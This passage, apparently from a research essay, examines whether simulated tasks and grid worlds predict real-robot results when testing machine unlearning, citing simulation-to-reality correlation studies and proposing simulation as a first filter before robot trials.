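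A simulator has to resemble the real task to predict real results. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), scores on a general set of simulated tasks had a correlation of −0.475 with results on real robots, so better simulated scores tended to go with worse real ones. Scores in simulations built to match the real conditions had a correlation of 0.895. The grids used for unlearning are much closer to the general tasks than to the matched simulations.

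All these studies compare how often robots succeed, but a test of forgetting also depends on how they behave. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that two policies with the same success rate can differ greatly in robustness. In one *X2Real* task, the same policy succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but it completed the task in different ways in the two settings. If a robot already behaves differently in simulation and reality, removing its habit in simulation may leave its real-world habit unchanged.

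Simple worlds can still serve as a cheap first filter. Researchers could discard methods that fail in a grid or a text household, try the rest in a simulator with cameras and physics, and test only the best few on a robot. To check the filter, they would have to run several unlearning methods both in simulation and on a robot and correlate the forgetting scores, as *Sim2Real Predictivity* did for success. Five methods would be a reasonable minimum, because the two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times.
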